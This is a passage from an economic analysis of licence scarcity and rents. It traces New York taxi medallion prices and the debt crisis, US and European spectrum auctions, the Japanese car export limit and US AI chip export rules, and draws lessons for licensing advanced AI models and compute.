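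The yearly average prices below come from *New York City Medallion Market's Rise, Fall, and Regulation Implications* (Song 2018), which draws mainly on records from the Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), the city's taxi regulator. The holder of an independent medallion may own only one and generally must drive the cab for part of the year. Corporate medallions come in groups of two or more, and their owners usually lease them to drivers.

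| Year | Independent medallion | Corporate medallion |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 1960 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| 1970 | $28,000 | $14,000 |
| 1980 | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| 1990 | $128,000 | $136,000 |
| 2000 | $217,000 | $254,000 |
| 2010 | $595,000 | $736,000 |
| 2013 | $904,000 | $1,162,000 |
| 2014 | $978,000 | $1,127,000 |
| 2015 | $737,000 | $853,000 |
| 2016 | $479,000 | $600,000 |
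| 2017 | $285,000 | $250,000 |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the last few are based on very few sales (17 in 2016). Bagchi, who used medians and excluded transfers within families, found that independent medallions lost 42 per cent of their value between 2014 and 2016. Song's averages fell by 51 per cent over the same period. Both agree on the peak and on when the fall began. By November 2019 the average price for all medallions was $164,518, according to the New York City Council.

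### What a buyer at $1 million was paying for

Suppose a medallion brings in $50,000 a year after all the costs of running the taxi, including the driver's pay. An investor who wants a 5 per cent return will pay

$50,000 / 0.05 = $1 million.

Economists say that the future rent is capitalised into the medallion's price. As with the lasting compute permit described earlier, the first holder keeps the gain and a later buyer earns only a normal return. A driver who borrows the whole price at 5 per cent pays the entire $50,000 to the lender in interest and keeps only ordinary pay for driving.

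The price also depends heavily on what buyers expect. If they expect the rent to grow by 2 per cent a year, the divisor falls to 0.03 and the medallion is worth about $1.67 million. If they think there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the limit will end, the divisor rises to about 0.10 and the medallion is worth $500,000.

Buyers once seem to have allowed for that second possibility. The Cato Institute's *Should Taxi Medallion Owners Be Compensated* describes an analysis, published in 1994, that compared the cost of leasing a medallion with the cost of buying one. At 5 per cent, the lease payments were worth $240,000 if they went on for ever, which means they came to $12,000 a year. Medallions were selling for $100,000. By the formula above, buyers were acting as if the limit had a 7 per cent chance of ending each year, although nobody had lifted it since the 1930s. (A buyer who simply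 wanted a 12 per cent return would have paid the same price without fearing deregulation at all.)

An independent medallion bought for about $100,000 in 1986 would have sold for about $900,000 in 2013, a gain of more than 8 per cent a year on top of the income from using it. Gains therefore went to anyone who owned a medallion while its price rose faster than expected, as well as to the holders of 1937. By 2012, according to TLC figures that Song cites, an owner could earn $30,000 to $80,000 a year by leasing one out. That is 3 to 8 per cent of $1 million, so a buyer at that price had much less protection if anything went wrong.

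### The transitional gains trap

Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, observed that many government programmes designed to help an industry don't seem to make the people in it any better off. He explained that such a programme produces gains when it begins, but prices later absorb those gains. The people now in the industry would still lose heavily if the programme ended, so they will fight to keep a rule that no longer enriches them.

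New York's medallions had passed from their first holders to new owners. By Song's count, owners transferred medallions about 9,350 times between 1982 and 1988 alone, although some medallions changed hands more than once. Wyman cites a 2015 estimate that drivers owned only a third of the city's cabs. The plaintiffs in one lawsuit over falling medallion values included two oncologists. The complaint said one of them was having to sell his apartment to refinance his medallion loan, because lease income no longer covered the payments.

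Announcing the end of the limit well in advance doesn't solve the problem. Kay (2004) points out in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* that nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose its value, so the price would fall immediately and the number of taxis might hardly rise. He thought restrictive licensing was practically irreversible. Ireland is a partial counterexample. It opened entry to the taxi trade, and its High Court ruled in 2001 that this didn't infringe licence holders' property rights. The government still paid some compensation under political pressure, and brought back limits on taxi numbers after the 2008 financial crisis.

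Taxi owners mostly fought expansion in court. In January 2011 Mayor Michael Bloomberg proposed a new class of taxi, later painted green, that could pick up street hails outside central Manhattan and the airports, in areas that yellow taxis rarely served. The governor signed the law that December, but taxi owners challenged it, and the Taxi and Limousine Commission issued no licences until June 2013, when the state's highest court upheld the law.

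The city had a financial interest in high medallion prices. It had taxed resales at 5 per cent since 1980, raised more than $300 million from medallion auctions in fiscal 2014, and budgeted for another $1.6 billion between 2015 and 2019. The New York Times' *As Thousands of Taxi Drivers Were Trapped in Loans* reports that a city policy analyst and several colleagues warned in 2010 that drivers were taking on loans they could not afford and that the market could collapse. WNYC's *Taxi Medallion Prices Drop 17%* (2014) reports that in November 2014 a spokesperson for the Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) called reports of a 17 per cent fall "speculative" and "misleading". The TLC's own *November 2014 Medallion Sales Chart* lists full sales of independent medallions that month at $830,000 to $850,000, one of them a foreclosure. The average that spring had been about $1 million.

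An auction lets the government collect the first gain but leaves the winning bidder in the same position as any other late buyer. In February 2014 the city received 297 bids for 168 medallions, and the winners offered between $805,000 and $965,000 each. By December, 58 buyers who had bid a total of $47 million in recent auctions had backed out.

### How ride-hailing firms got round the limit

Medallion owners had a monopoly only on street hails. Since the 1980s the city had also licensed "for-hire vehicles", which passengers had to book in advance, without limiting their number. As long as booking meant a phone call and a wait, these cars took little of the taxis' business. Smartphones then let passengers book a car in seconds and have it arrive within minutes. In 2011 the TLC licensed the ride-hailing company Uber to dispatch for-hire vehicles. Uber's cars needed no medallions, because the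 city treated a request through an app as a booking.

Medallion owners and for-hire car companies each tried to get the regulator to shut their rivals out of the market. Owners and their lenders argued in court that their exclusive right to accept hails covered electronic hails. If they had won, Uber could not have operated in its existing form. A rule against drivers using electronic devices kept yellow taxis off the apps until a pilot program in 2013–14, which for-hire car companies sued to stop.

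The courts sided with the city. A judge in Queens ruled in 2015 that for-hire vehicles could accept electronic hails, and Wyman knew of no American case in which medallion owners had won compensation for the loss of their monopoly. Richard Posner, who wrote *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, rejected such a claim in a Milwaukee case. He accepted that taxi permits were property but held that they gave their owners no control over substitutes such as Uber.

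By March 2015 there were more Uber cars than yellow taxis in New York, and by 2018 the city had more than 80,000 for-hire vehicles. The average taxi's daily fares fell by 52 per cent between September 2013 and September 2019, to $225. Medallion prices fell much further because they depend on the rent, which is only what remains of fares after costs. A taxi that took $470 a day in 2013 would have earned about $170,000 a year. If $50,000 of that was rent, a 30 per cent fall in fares would have wiped it out unless costs fell too. The city stopped issuing most new for-hire licences in August 2018, but medallion prices did not recover.

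It is unclear how much of the collapse Uber caused. Bagchi found that medallion prices tended to rise with taxi revenues and fall as interest rates and Google searches for "Uber" rose. But he had no comparable market without ride-hailing, and other things were changing at the same time, including the arrival of the green taxis. Prices also kept rising for about three years after Uber arrived. Rosenthal, who investigated the market for the *New York Times*, traced much of the damage to industry leaders who had pushed up prices and steered drivers into reckless loans. The two explanations are compatible, since easy credit probably pushed prices above what the rent could justify, and Uber then took away much of the rent.

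### Debt and relief

*Distressed Drivers*, a law review note from 2022, describes a driver who borrowed the full $385,000 price of his medallion. As the medallion rose in value, his lender let him borrow more against it, and he paid for a new car and his daughter's wedding. Rosenthal describes another driver, who made about $30,000 in the year he signed a contract to pay $1.7 million. Someone who owed $900,000 on a medallion worth $165,000 could not clear the debt by selling it. At least eight drivers died by suicide in 2018, according to *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* (Khalifeh, 2026).

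Some lenders also failed. In September 2015, New York State took over Montauk Credit Union, which specialised in medallion loans. Unlike most drivers, Medallion Financial, a larger lender, could spread its risk, and it moved into other kinds of lending. Its president told Davis (2026, *Medallion Financial Relocates to 9K SF at Hartz Group's 667 Madison Avenue*) that medallions now make up less than 1 per cent of its $3 billion portfolio.

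The Cato Institute article opposes compensation, partly because investors can diversify and partly because the price they paid already reflected the risk of a policy change. Both arguments are weaker for a driver who put everything into one medallion at the 2014 price. Wyman also finds no general economic case for compensation, but she says fairness might justify helping owners of a single medallion. She would pay them in cash and let the competition continue.

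In November 2021, after drivers held a hunger strike outside City Hall, New York City reached a deal with Marblegate, the largest holder of medallion loans, to cut eligible owners' debts to $200,000 per medallion. The city paid $30,000 of that as a grant and guaranteed the remaining $170,000. Lenders wrote off any debt above $200,000.

### Expiry dates and substitutes for AI licences

A government that limits the number of AI licences can avoid much of this trouble by making them expire. At a 5 per cent discount rate, the right to $50,000 a year is worth $1 million if it lasts for ever, $386,000 if it lasts ten years (the term of the charters in one proposed AI bill) and $216,000 if it lasts five. The value falls to zero by the end of the term, so the government can then change the limit without destroying anyone's investment. This works only if holders doubt they will get the licence again.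 If renewal is automatic, buyers will treat a ten-year licence as permanent and pay close to $1 million.

Banning the sale of licences is a less reliable remedy when companies hold them, because investors can still trade the companies' shares, and the share price will include the rent. Someone who buys those shares late is in much the same position as someone who bought a medallion in 2014.

Both remedies have drawbacks. A company with two years left on its licence will hesitate to build a data centre that takes ten years to pay off. If companies can't sell their licences, one that has fallen behind may keep its licence while a better company waits for one.

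Substitutes could keep the rent low however long the licence lasts. In the compute market described earlier, a cap of 120 billion chip-hours pushed the price to $4 and created $240 billion of rent. If buyers could get equally good compute outside the cap for $2.50, permit holders could charge no more than that, and their rent would fall to $60 billion. Total use would rise to 150 billion hours, 30 billion above the limit.

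The nearest substitutes for licensed advanced AI models would be foreign models and open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. A licence would be worth little if these were nearly as good as the licensed models, but if they lagged well behind, it could be worth a great deal to companies whose customers need the best available. Licence holders would then have the same reason to seek restrictions on open-weight and foreign models as medallion owners had to argue that an app request was a street hail. Officials worried about safety might want those restrictions too, because the substitutes would defeat the purpose of the limit.

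## Spectrum auctions and dominant bidders

Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that broadcasters, mobile networks and satellites use to send signals. Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere, so governments limit who may transmit. A licence for a good frequency can therefore be worth billions of dollars. The United States used to give these licences away, first after hearings and then by lottery, but since 1994 it has sold most new ones at auction. If bidders compete, an auction brings most of the scarcity rent to the treasury. The usual worry is that the richest incumbent will buy all the licences.

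### From hearings and lotteries to auctions

From 1927 the federal government chose among rival applicants through comparative hearings. Lawyers argued over which applicant would best serve the "public interest", and the winner paid nothing. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over the job in 1934. The Supreme Court endorsed tight control in 1943, reasoning that only a fixed number of stations could operate without interfering with one another.

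The economist Ronald Coase attacked this reasoning in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). As Hazlett, Porter and Smith recount in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (2009), he pointed out that land, labour and capital are scarce too, and that scarcity alone doesn't call for government regulation. Someone has to define who may transmit where and at what power, but once the government has defined such a right, it can sell it as easily as give it away. Coase also wanted owners to be free to rearrange their rights, so that a station could pay its neighbour to accept more interference if the extra broadcasting was worth more than the harm. He wrote that the aim should be to maximise output, not to minimise interference.

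Coase credited the idea of selling licences to Leo Herzel, a law student who had proposed it in 1951. Owners were already selling radio and television stations with their licences attached, but communications experts said that Coase didn't understand radio and that nobody could own airwaves.

By 1981 the FCC had to award more than 1,400 mobile phone licences, two in each of 734 local areas. It asked Congress for permission to hold auctions, but Congress allowed lotteries instead. Hazlett (1998) reports in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* that "application mills" prepared the engineering and financial paperwork for thousands of supposed phone companies, because applicants had to show that they could build a network. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, and Hazlett puts the money wasted on them at between $500 million and $1 billion.

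Many winners never ran a phone network. According to RCR Wireless, they included a beauty salon owner, a group of dentists and a model-train enthusiast. McCaw Cellular, a growing phone company, sent an employee around the country to buy their licences. One winner expected $100,000 for his, and the McCaw buyer said he was prepared to pay seven times as much. The licences reached phone companies, but the rent went to people who had only filed an application. Resale also took time and money. Hazlett cites an FCC estimate that assembling two national networks had probably cost more than $1 billion in brokers' fees alone.

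Hazlett argues that Congress avoided auctions because they would have set a precedent that the rent belonged to the Treasury. That threatened broadcasters, who held free licences, and politicians, who could use the licences to influence what broadcasters put on air. The 1993 law that authorised auctions excluded broadcasting and the renewal of existing licences. In 1996 Congress promised each existing television station a free second licence for digital broadcasting. Estimates of the value of these licences ranged from $12.5 billion to $70 billion. The House voted 408 to 16 against a proposal to auction them.

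The FCC's first auction, in July 1994, sold ten paging licences for $617 million in five days. By the end of 2008 the FCC had held 73 auctions and collected $52.6 billion. The FCC told Congress that auctions were also faster, taking an average of 233 days to award a licence, compared with 412 for lotteries and 720 for hearings, as RCR Wireless reported in *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*.

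### What a dominant firm will pay to keep a rival out

Michigan congressman John Dingell complained in 1991 that only the richest bidders would win an auction. Kwerel and Strack (2001), who helped run the auctions as FCC staff, replied in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* that investors want the highest return, so they will lend to whichever bidder has the most profitable plan, rich or not. This is a fair answer to the worry about wealth, but a dominant firm's plan may be the most profitable because it keeps prices high.

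In a filing to the FCC, the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (2013) distinguished a licence's use value, which is what a firm can earn by using the spectrum, from its foreclosure value, which is what it gains by keeping the spectrum from a rival. A firm will bid up to the sum of the two, but only the use value reflects any benefit to customers.

Suppose a licence has a use value of $300 million to the largest carrier and $500 million to a smaller rival. If the rival gets it, price competition will reduce the large carrier's profit by $400 million. The large carrier will therefore pay up to $700 million, and it wins at a little over $500 million. The rival can't match the offer because most of the profit the large carrier would lose goes to customers, who don't take part in the auction, as lower prices. If the licence were worth only $350 million to the rival, the large carrier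 could buy it and leave the spectrum idle, and the profit it protected would still exceed the price it paid.

The Department thought the risk was serious because the two leading carriers, Verizon and AT&T, held 78 per cent of low-frequency spectrum. Low frequencies travel further and penetrate buildings better, so a carrier without them needs more towers to cover the same area. The Department asked for auction rules that would let the two smaller national carriers, Sprint and T-Mobile, buy some of this spectrum. AT&T's general counsel said such rules would "rig" the auction, as Next TV reported in *AT&T Accuses DOJ of Advising FCC to Rig Spectrum Auctions*. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, argued that foreclosure value was not a sufficient reason to favour particular companies.

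A regulator can't tell from a high bid whether a carrier wants to use the spectrum or keep it from rivals. Large carriers also have legitimate reasons to want more spectrum, and the Department accepted that doubling a carrier's spectrum can sometimes more than double its capacity. Foreclosure is also expensive where there are two or three dominant firms, since each would rather let another pay to keep the newcomer out. And it fails if the government keeps releasing spectrum, because the dominant firm has to win every time. A compute cap would lack that last protection, because the government can't release more permits without giving up some of the safety it wanted.

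### The British auction of 2000 and its imitators

Britain already had four mobile networks when it auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) mobile services in March and April 2000. If it had sold only four licences, potential newcomers would have expected the four incumbents to win them and might not have bid. The government instead sold five and barred the incumbents from bidding for one of the two largest.

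Nine newcomers entered alongside the four incumbents, and the auction raised about £22.5 billion. A company backed by Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong won the reserved licence for £4.4 billion. Vodafone paid £6.0 billion for a licence with slightly less spectrum, so the reservation probably saved the newcomer well over £1 billion. Hutchison opened a fifth network, called 3, in 2003, but two of the older networks merged in 2010 and 3 merged with Vodafone in 2025, leaving Britain with three networks. Kwerel and Strack had warned that auction rules need to be backed by a policy against harmful mergers.

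Other European governments held similar auctions within months and got very different results. Paul Klemperer, an economist who had helped design the British one, compared them in *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (2002).

| Auction | Licences sold | Firms bidding | Revenue per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, March–April 2000 | 5 | 13 | €650 |
| Netherlands, July 2000 | 5 | 6 | €170 |
| Germany, July–August 2000 | 6 | 7 | €615 |
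| Switzerland, November–December 2000 | 4 | 4 | €20 |

Investors were losing enthusiasm for telecoms during 2000, which explains some of the fall. It can't explain the Dutch result, since Germany raised more than three times as much per head only weeks later.

Klemperer blames the Dutch decision to sell five licences in a country with five incumbents, using an ascending auction. In that format, bidders keep raising their offers until only the winners are left. Suppose an incumbent values a licence at €100 million and a newcomer at €80 million. The incumbent can see and beat any bid the newcomer is willing to make. The newcomer expects to lose, so it either stays out to save the cost of preparing a bid or partners with an incumbent. Most of the strong potential entrants in the Netherlands chose to partner. Versatel, the only newcomer to bid, gave up after an incumbent threatened to sue, alleging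 that it was bidding only to raise rivals' costs. In Switzerland, companies combined just before the auction, leaving four bidders for four licences, which sold at the reserve price.

A sealed-bid auction gives the weaker firm a chance. The incumbent must make one offer without seeing the others, and it will bid below €100 million because it wants some profit. If it bids €70 million, the newcomer can win with €75 million. Denmark, which had four incumbents, sold four licences by sealed bid in 2001. Hutchison won one, and an incumbent went without. A licence may go to a firm that values it less, but a government that wants new entrants may accept that risk.

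Germany's result might look like a success for open bidding, but the high price came partly from what seems to have been an attempt at foreclosure. The government offered 12 blocks of spectrum and let each firm buy two or three. Once the seventh bidder had dropped out, six firms could have taken two blocks each. The two largest incumbents kept bidding for a third block, which would have forced out another firm, and then stopped. They had pushed up the price by billions of euros without changing the outcome. (They may simply have wanted the extra capacity.)

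With so few bidders, collusion is another danger. Klemperer describes Germany's 1999 auction of ten blocks of spectrum. Mannesmann first bid 20 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 18.18 million on the other five. The rules required any new bid to be at least 10 per cent higher, and 18.18 million plus 10 per cent is almost exactly 20 million. Its rival T-Mobil took this as an offer to split the blocks evenly at 20 million and raised the bid on the cheaper five. The auction ended after two rounds. The Department of Justice later supported an FCC plan to publish the leading bids in an auction without naming the bidders, which makes it harder for bidders to signal to each other and to punish a rival that breaks a collusive agreement.

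### Holding limits and discounts for small firms

The FCC adopted a version of the Department's advice for its "incentive auction" of 2016–17, in which television stations could sell their frequencies and mobile companies bid for them. In each area, the FCC reserved up to 30 megahertz, out of the 70 it eventually sold, for companies that didn't already hold much low-frequency spectrum. AT&T and Verizon could not bid for the reserved part in most of the country.

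T-Mobile was the biggest buyer. It spent about $8 billion on 45 per cent of the spectrum sold, which gave it the low-frequency coverage it had lacked. It is hard to know how much the reservation helped. AT&T spent less than $1 billion and Verizon bought nothing, although both could have bid freely for the unreserved part. Either they had little interest in foreclosing T-Mobile by then, or the reservation had made foreclosure pointless.

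The gains for competition were not secure either. T-Mobile merged with Sprint in 2020. Dish, a satellite television company that had spent $6.2 billion in the auction, was supposed to replace Sprint as the fourth national network. In 2025 its parent agreed to sell AT&T about $23 billion of licences, including low-frequency spectrum in the band the FCC had sold in 2017. If winners can resell their licences, a limit that applies only during the auction may just delay the dominant firm's purchase.

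Discounts for small firms have a worse record. The 1993 law required the FCC to ensure that small businesses, rural phone companies and firms owned by women or minorities could win some licences. By 1997 such firms made up 484 of the 608 winners. That count doesn't reflect the value of their licences, and some of the largest winners couldn't pay.

In 1996 the FCC set aside a group of licences, the "C block", for smaller companies. It gave them a 25 per cent discount and let most of them pay over ten years. Because little was due at the start, a company could bid high, keep the gain if spectrum rose in value, and go bankrupt if the value fell. Winning bids came to about $10 billion. By September 1997 financial analysts doubted that the government would get all its money on time, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Impending Defaults by Winning Bidders in the FCC's C Block Auction*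 (1997).

NextWave, a new company, had bid $4.7 billion for 63 licences and paid about a tenth of that. It filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC cancelled the licences and auctioned them again in January 2001, when bidders offered about $16 billion. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the cancellation had broken bankruptcy law, which forbids a government agency from revoking a licence just because a bankrupt company hasn't paid its debts. NextWave kept its licences. It sold some to Cingular for $1.4 billion, and Verizon Wireless later bought what was left of the company for about $3 billion. The scheme was meant to bring in new competitors, but it tied up the spectrum for years and ended up supplying two of the largest incumbents.

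Large companies can also benefit from discounts meant for small bidders by backing companies that qualify. eWeek reported that in the January 2001 auction, Alaska Native Wireless and Salmon PCS qualified as "very small" companies and so for a 25 per cent discount. AT&T Wireless owned 39.9 per cent of the first and planned to use some of its spectrum, while Cingular backed the second. Allegheny Communications, a small company with no such backer, had set aside $20 million to compete in San Antonio but dropped out as the price there climbed towards $40 million. In 2015 the FCC refused $3.3 billion in discounts to two small bidders after finding that Dish controlled them. To prevent this, a regulator has to investigate who finances and directs each bidder, which brings back some of the discretion that auctions were meant to remove.

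### How satellite companies bargained for part of the rent

In 2017 and 2018 the satellite companies Intelsat and SES, later joined by two others, proposed to sell spectrum they were using. The frequencies, part of the "C-band", carried television programmes to cable systems and broadcasters across the United States, and mobile carriers wanted them for fifth-generation (5G) networks. The companies hadn't bought these rights at auction. They offered to fit their own traffic into part of the band, sell the rest privately and keep the proceeds, and said nobody else could clear it as quickly.

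Critics in Congress objected to letting companies based largely abroad sell American airwaves. The satellite companies offered to share some of the money with the Treasury, but in November 2019 the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, chose a public auction. The auction ended in early 2021 and raised about $81 billion in bids, the most any American spectrum auction had raised. Verizon and AT&T made 85 per cent of the winning bids by value.

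The satellite companies still did well. The FCC promised them up to $9.7 billion if they cleared the spectrum by deadlines in 2021 and 2023, instead of at the end of 2025. Intelsat's share was about $4.9 billion and SES's about $4.0 billion. The winning bidders had to pay this on top of their bids, along with the cost of moving, which included new satellites.

The satellite companies received $9.7 billion for leaving early, which was roughly what the early start was worth to the carriers. To a bidder with a 5 per cent cost of capital, getting $81 billion worth of spectrum two years earlier is worth about $7.5 billion, and carriers received some of it in the largest cities four years earlier. The satellite companies recovered their moving costs separately, so they captured most of the gain from leaving quickly. They were able to do this because only they could vacate the spectrum.

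Television stations had got a larger share in the incentive auction, about $10 billion, or just over half of the $19.8 billion that mobile companies bid. Many of the stations or their predecessors had received their licences free. A station could refuse to sell and go on broadcasting, although the FCC could move it to another channel. The satellite companies could only threaten delay and lawsuits, because the FCC claimed the power to move them eventually, and their payment equalled 12 per cent of the bids. If somebody already occupies what the government wants to sell, their share of the rent depends on how much trouble they can cause by staying, so an auction doesn't settle who gets the rent.

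### Whether customers pay for the auction

Kwerel (2000), in *Spectrum Auctions Do Not Raise the Price of Wireless Services*, rejects the common assumption that a company that has paid billions for a licence will charge its customers more to get the money back. The payment is a sunk cost, which the company can't recover whatever it does next, so it should have no effect on the price that earns the most from then on.

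A carrier that spends $10 a month to serve each customer might have 10 million customers at a monthly price of $30 and 7 million at $35. Before the cost of its licence, it would earn $200 million a month at $30 and $175 million at $35. It will therefore charge $30 whether the licence was free or cost $5 billion, because charging $35 would bring in less in either case. If the government instead collects $10 a month for each customer, the carrier earns $100 million at $30 and $105 million at $35, so it raises its price.

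The same logic explains why power companies charged customers for emission permits that they had received free, because using a permit meant they couldn't sell it. What customers pay depends on how scarce the right is. If a government sells fewer licences to drive up the bids, prices will rise as the auction's critics predict, but because of the scarcity rather than the bids themselves. Kwerel and Strack therefore assume that the government makes as much spectrum available as it can. Hazlett and colleagues think that American policy has fallen short of this, and that licence auctions may even have made the shortage worse.

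Kwerel tested whether the price of a licence feeds through to customers, using mobile phone prices in 30 large American cities between 1985 and 1998. The original holders had received their licences free, and many later sold them. If the buyers passed on what they had paid, phone prices should have risen after a sale. Instead, they fell by an average of 12 per cent between the three years before a sale and the three years after, compared with 10 per cent in cities without a sale. From one year before to one year after, they fell by 5 per cent with a sale and 8 per cent without.

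Neither comparison suggests a large effect, but the evidence is rough. Kwerel called the analysis preliminary and didn't report margins of error. Results for single licences ranged from a 19 per cent rise in Philadelphia to a 45 per cent fall in San Diego. Many of the sales also took place in 1995, just as new competitors were about to enter. By contrast, Kwerel mentions a consultancy's advice to Hong Kong's regulator that choosing licensees on merit could make prices 30 per cent lower than an auction would.

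The best evidence against the sunk-cost argument is a laboratory experiment reported in Theo Offerman and Jan Potters's *Does Auctioning of Entry Licences Induce Collusion?* (2006). Volunteers played companies that set prices in a small market. When two companies competed, prices were higher on average if the players had bought their places at auction, but the auction made no difference when one company had the market to itself. A monopolist already charges the most profitable price, while competitors can raise prices if they tacitly cooperate. Offerman and Potters suggest that players who had paid a large fee were more willing to risk trying this. Frontier AI developers selling to the same customers would be closer to the market with two companies.

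High fees could also reduce investment if lenders won't finance a company that is already deep in debt. Research by the GSMA, which represents mobile operators and so has an interest in lower fees, links high spectrum prices to slower network construction. Kwerel and Strack argue that a profitable network will eventually get built even if the first owner goes bankrupt, but they concede that a long legal dispute can delay it. NextWave won its licences in 1996, and most of that spectrum was still unused when the Supreme Court ruled in its case seven years later.

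## Export limits on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. These export controls restrict how many chips reach certain countries but don't limit how many companies inside the United States can buy, so the same chip can be worth more in a restricted country than in the United States. The government has never auctioned the right to export chips to these countries. Smugglers have collected some of the difference in value, data-centre owners in Southeast Asia have rented chips to Chinese companies, and since August 2025 the US government has asked for a share too.

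### The limit on Japanese cars

Economists have studied an earlier trade limit, on Japanese cars, much more closely. On 1 May 1981, under pressure from Washington, the Japanese government announced that it would limit car exports to the United States to 1.68 million in the year to March 1982. American carmakers had asked for protection from Japanese competition. Japan's trade ministry grandfathered the Japanese carmakers, dividing the quota among them largely according to past sales. They kept the scarcity rent, which would have gone to the US treasury under a tariff.

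In a 1992 review of the available estimates, the economist Robert Feenstra put this rent at $2.2 billion to $7.9 billion a year in the mid-1980s. The deadweight loss to the United States was much smaller, at $0.2 billion to $1.2 billion. *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* (Levinsohn, Berry and Pakes, 1999) therefore counted the tariff revenue the government had given up, as well as the effects on consumers and company profits.

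The limit applied to the number of Japanese cars, so exporters sent more expensive ones. Better quality explained most of the rise in import prices in the first year, and by one early estimate Americans' loss that year was only about 3 per cent of what they spent on Japanese cars. No more than 5 per cent of the laid-off car workers returned to work because of the limit. Japanese companies could avoid it by building cars in the United States, as Honda did in Ohio from 1982.

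In 1985 the Reagan administration stopped asking Japan to limit its car exports to the United States, but Japan kept a limit, at a higher level, until 1994. It did so partly because it feared a harsher American law. The exporters also had less reason to object than most companies under a limit, because they collected the higher prices it caused.

### National ceilings under the AI Diffusion Rule

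In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration tried to limit chip sales to most of the world. The AI Diffusion Rule, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS (2025)), set no ceiling for 18 close allies. Sales to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would generally be refused. Each remaining country, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, had a ceiling of 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on.

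The ceiling was about 50,000 advanced chips per country, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which works out to roughly 15,800 units of performance per chip. Because the ceiling counted performance, a chip twice as powerful used up twice as much of it, which dealt with the problem that the car limit had run into. A government that gave Washington security assurances could double its ceiling. Once a country reached its limit, BIS would refuse further licences.

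There were three ways round the national ceilings. The table gives the limits in chips of 15,800 units.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Counted against the national ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any buyer outside the embargoed countries | 1,700 chips per buyer per year | No |
| Ordinary licence | Any other buyer in a middle-tier country | 50,000 chips for the whole country | Yes |
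| National authorisation | Approved companies from any country not under embargo | 320,000 chips per company in each country by 2027 | No |
| Universal authorisation | Approved companies from the United States and the 18 allies | 7 per cent of the company's chips in any one middle-tier country, and 25 per cent in all of them together | No |

The universal authorisation suited large American cloud companies. One that owned two million chips could put 140,000 of them in Malaysia, nearly three times the ceiling shared by all ordinary buyers there. A company with 100,000 chips could put only 7,000 there. Because the allowance was a percentage of all the chips a company owned, it could place more abroad by building more at home, much as Indian manufacturers once obtained import licences by enlarging their factories. Here the incentive was partly deliberate, because the White House wanted the training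 of frontier models to stay in the United States. The rule also required American companies with this status to keep at least half their computing power there.

Local companies could also get authorisations. By 2027 a national authorisation would have covered more than six times the ceiling for an entire country, and an American company would have needed about 4.6 million chips for its 7 per cent limit to match that. But a local company needed a separate authorisation for each country, while an American cloud company could apply once for the whole world. The local company also had to give BIS a list of its customers, and it usually needed an agreement between its own government and Washington.

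Both groups had to meet security standards based on those for sensitive US government data, and an outside assessor had to certify their compliance every year. They also had to show that they didn't depend on advanced Chinese chips or networking equipment. Much of the cost of meeting these requirements is fixed, and the large American cloud companies already met similar standards in order to sell to federal agencies.

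The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), called the rule a "global rationing system" and warned that companies without an authorisation were now in a race for their country's quota. BIS confirmed in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that chips for authorised companies would not count against that quota. This prevented a large authorised company from taking the whole allocation, but smaller buyers still had to compete with each other for it.

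Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, opposed the rule. So did Oracle, which was building large data centres in Malaysia. The European Commission complained that the rule treated some member states worse than others. Even Microsoft, an obvious candidate for universal authorisation, asked the Trump administration to remove the quantity limits and keep the security standards. It apparently valued a larger foreign market more than protection from local rivals. Anthropic, an AI developer that buys computing power, wanted the government to keep the rule and tighten parts of it.

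In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The ceilings therefore never stopped a sale, and nobody can measure the rent they would have created. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the administration formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, as part of a new rule on chips in foreign data centres.

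The new rule has no national ceilings, but it again gives American companies easier access. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence decision. The size of this advantage depends on how quickly BIS decides and how often it refuses. The difference has a security rationale, because BIS believes that chips sent to these countries are more likely to end up in China, but it also burdens local companies that do not divert chips.

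### Selling to China for a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits on sales to China. In August, Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's equivalent in China. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of a much more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, if the government received 25 per cent.

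A revenue share works as a charge on each licensed sale. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to supply and sells in China for $30,000. A 25 per cent share gives the government $7,500 and leaves the seller $12,500 of the $20,000 margin. If the licences cover fewer chips than Chinese customers want, the price depends on what those customers will pay, so the $7,500 comes out of the seller's profit. If the seller can export as many chips as it likes, the share acts like a higher cost. The seller must then charge at least $13,333 to break even, and its most profitable price goes up.

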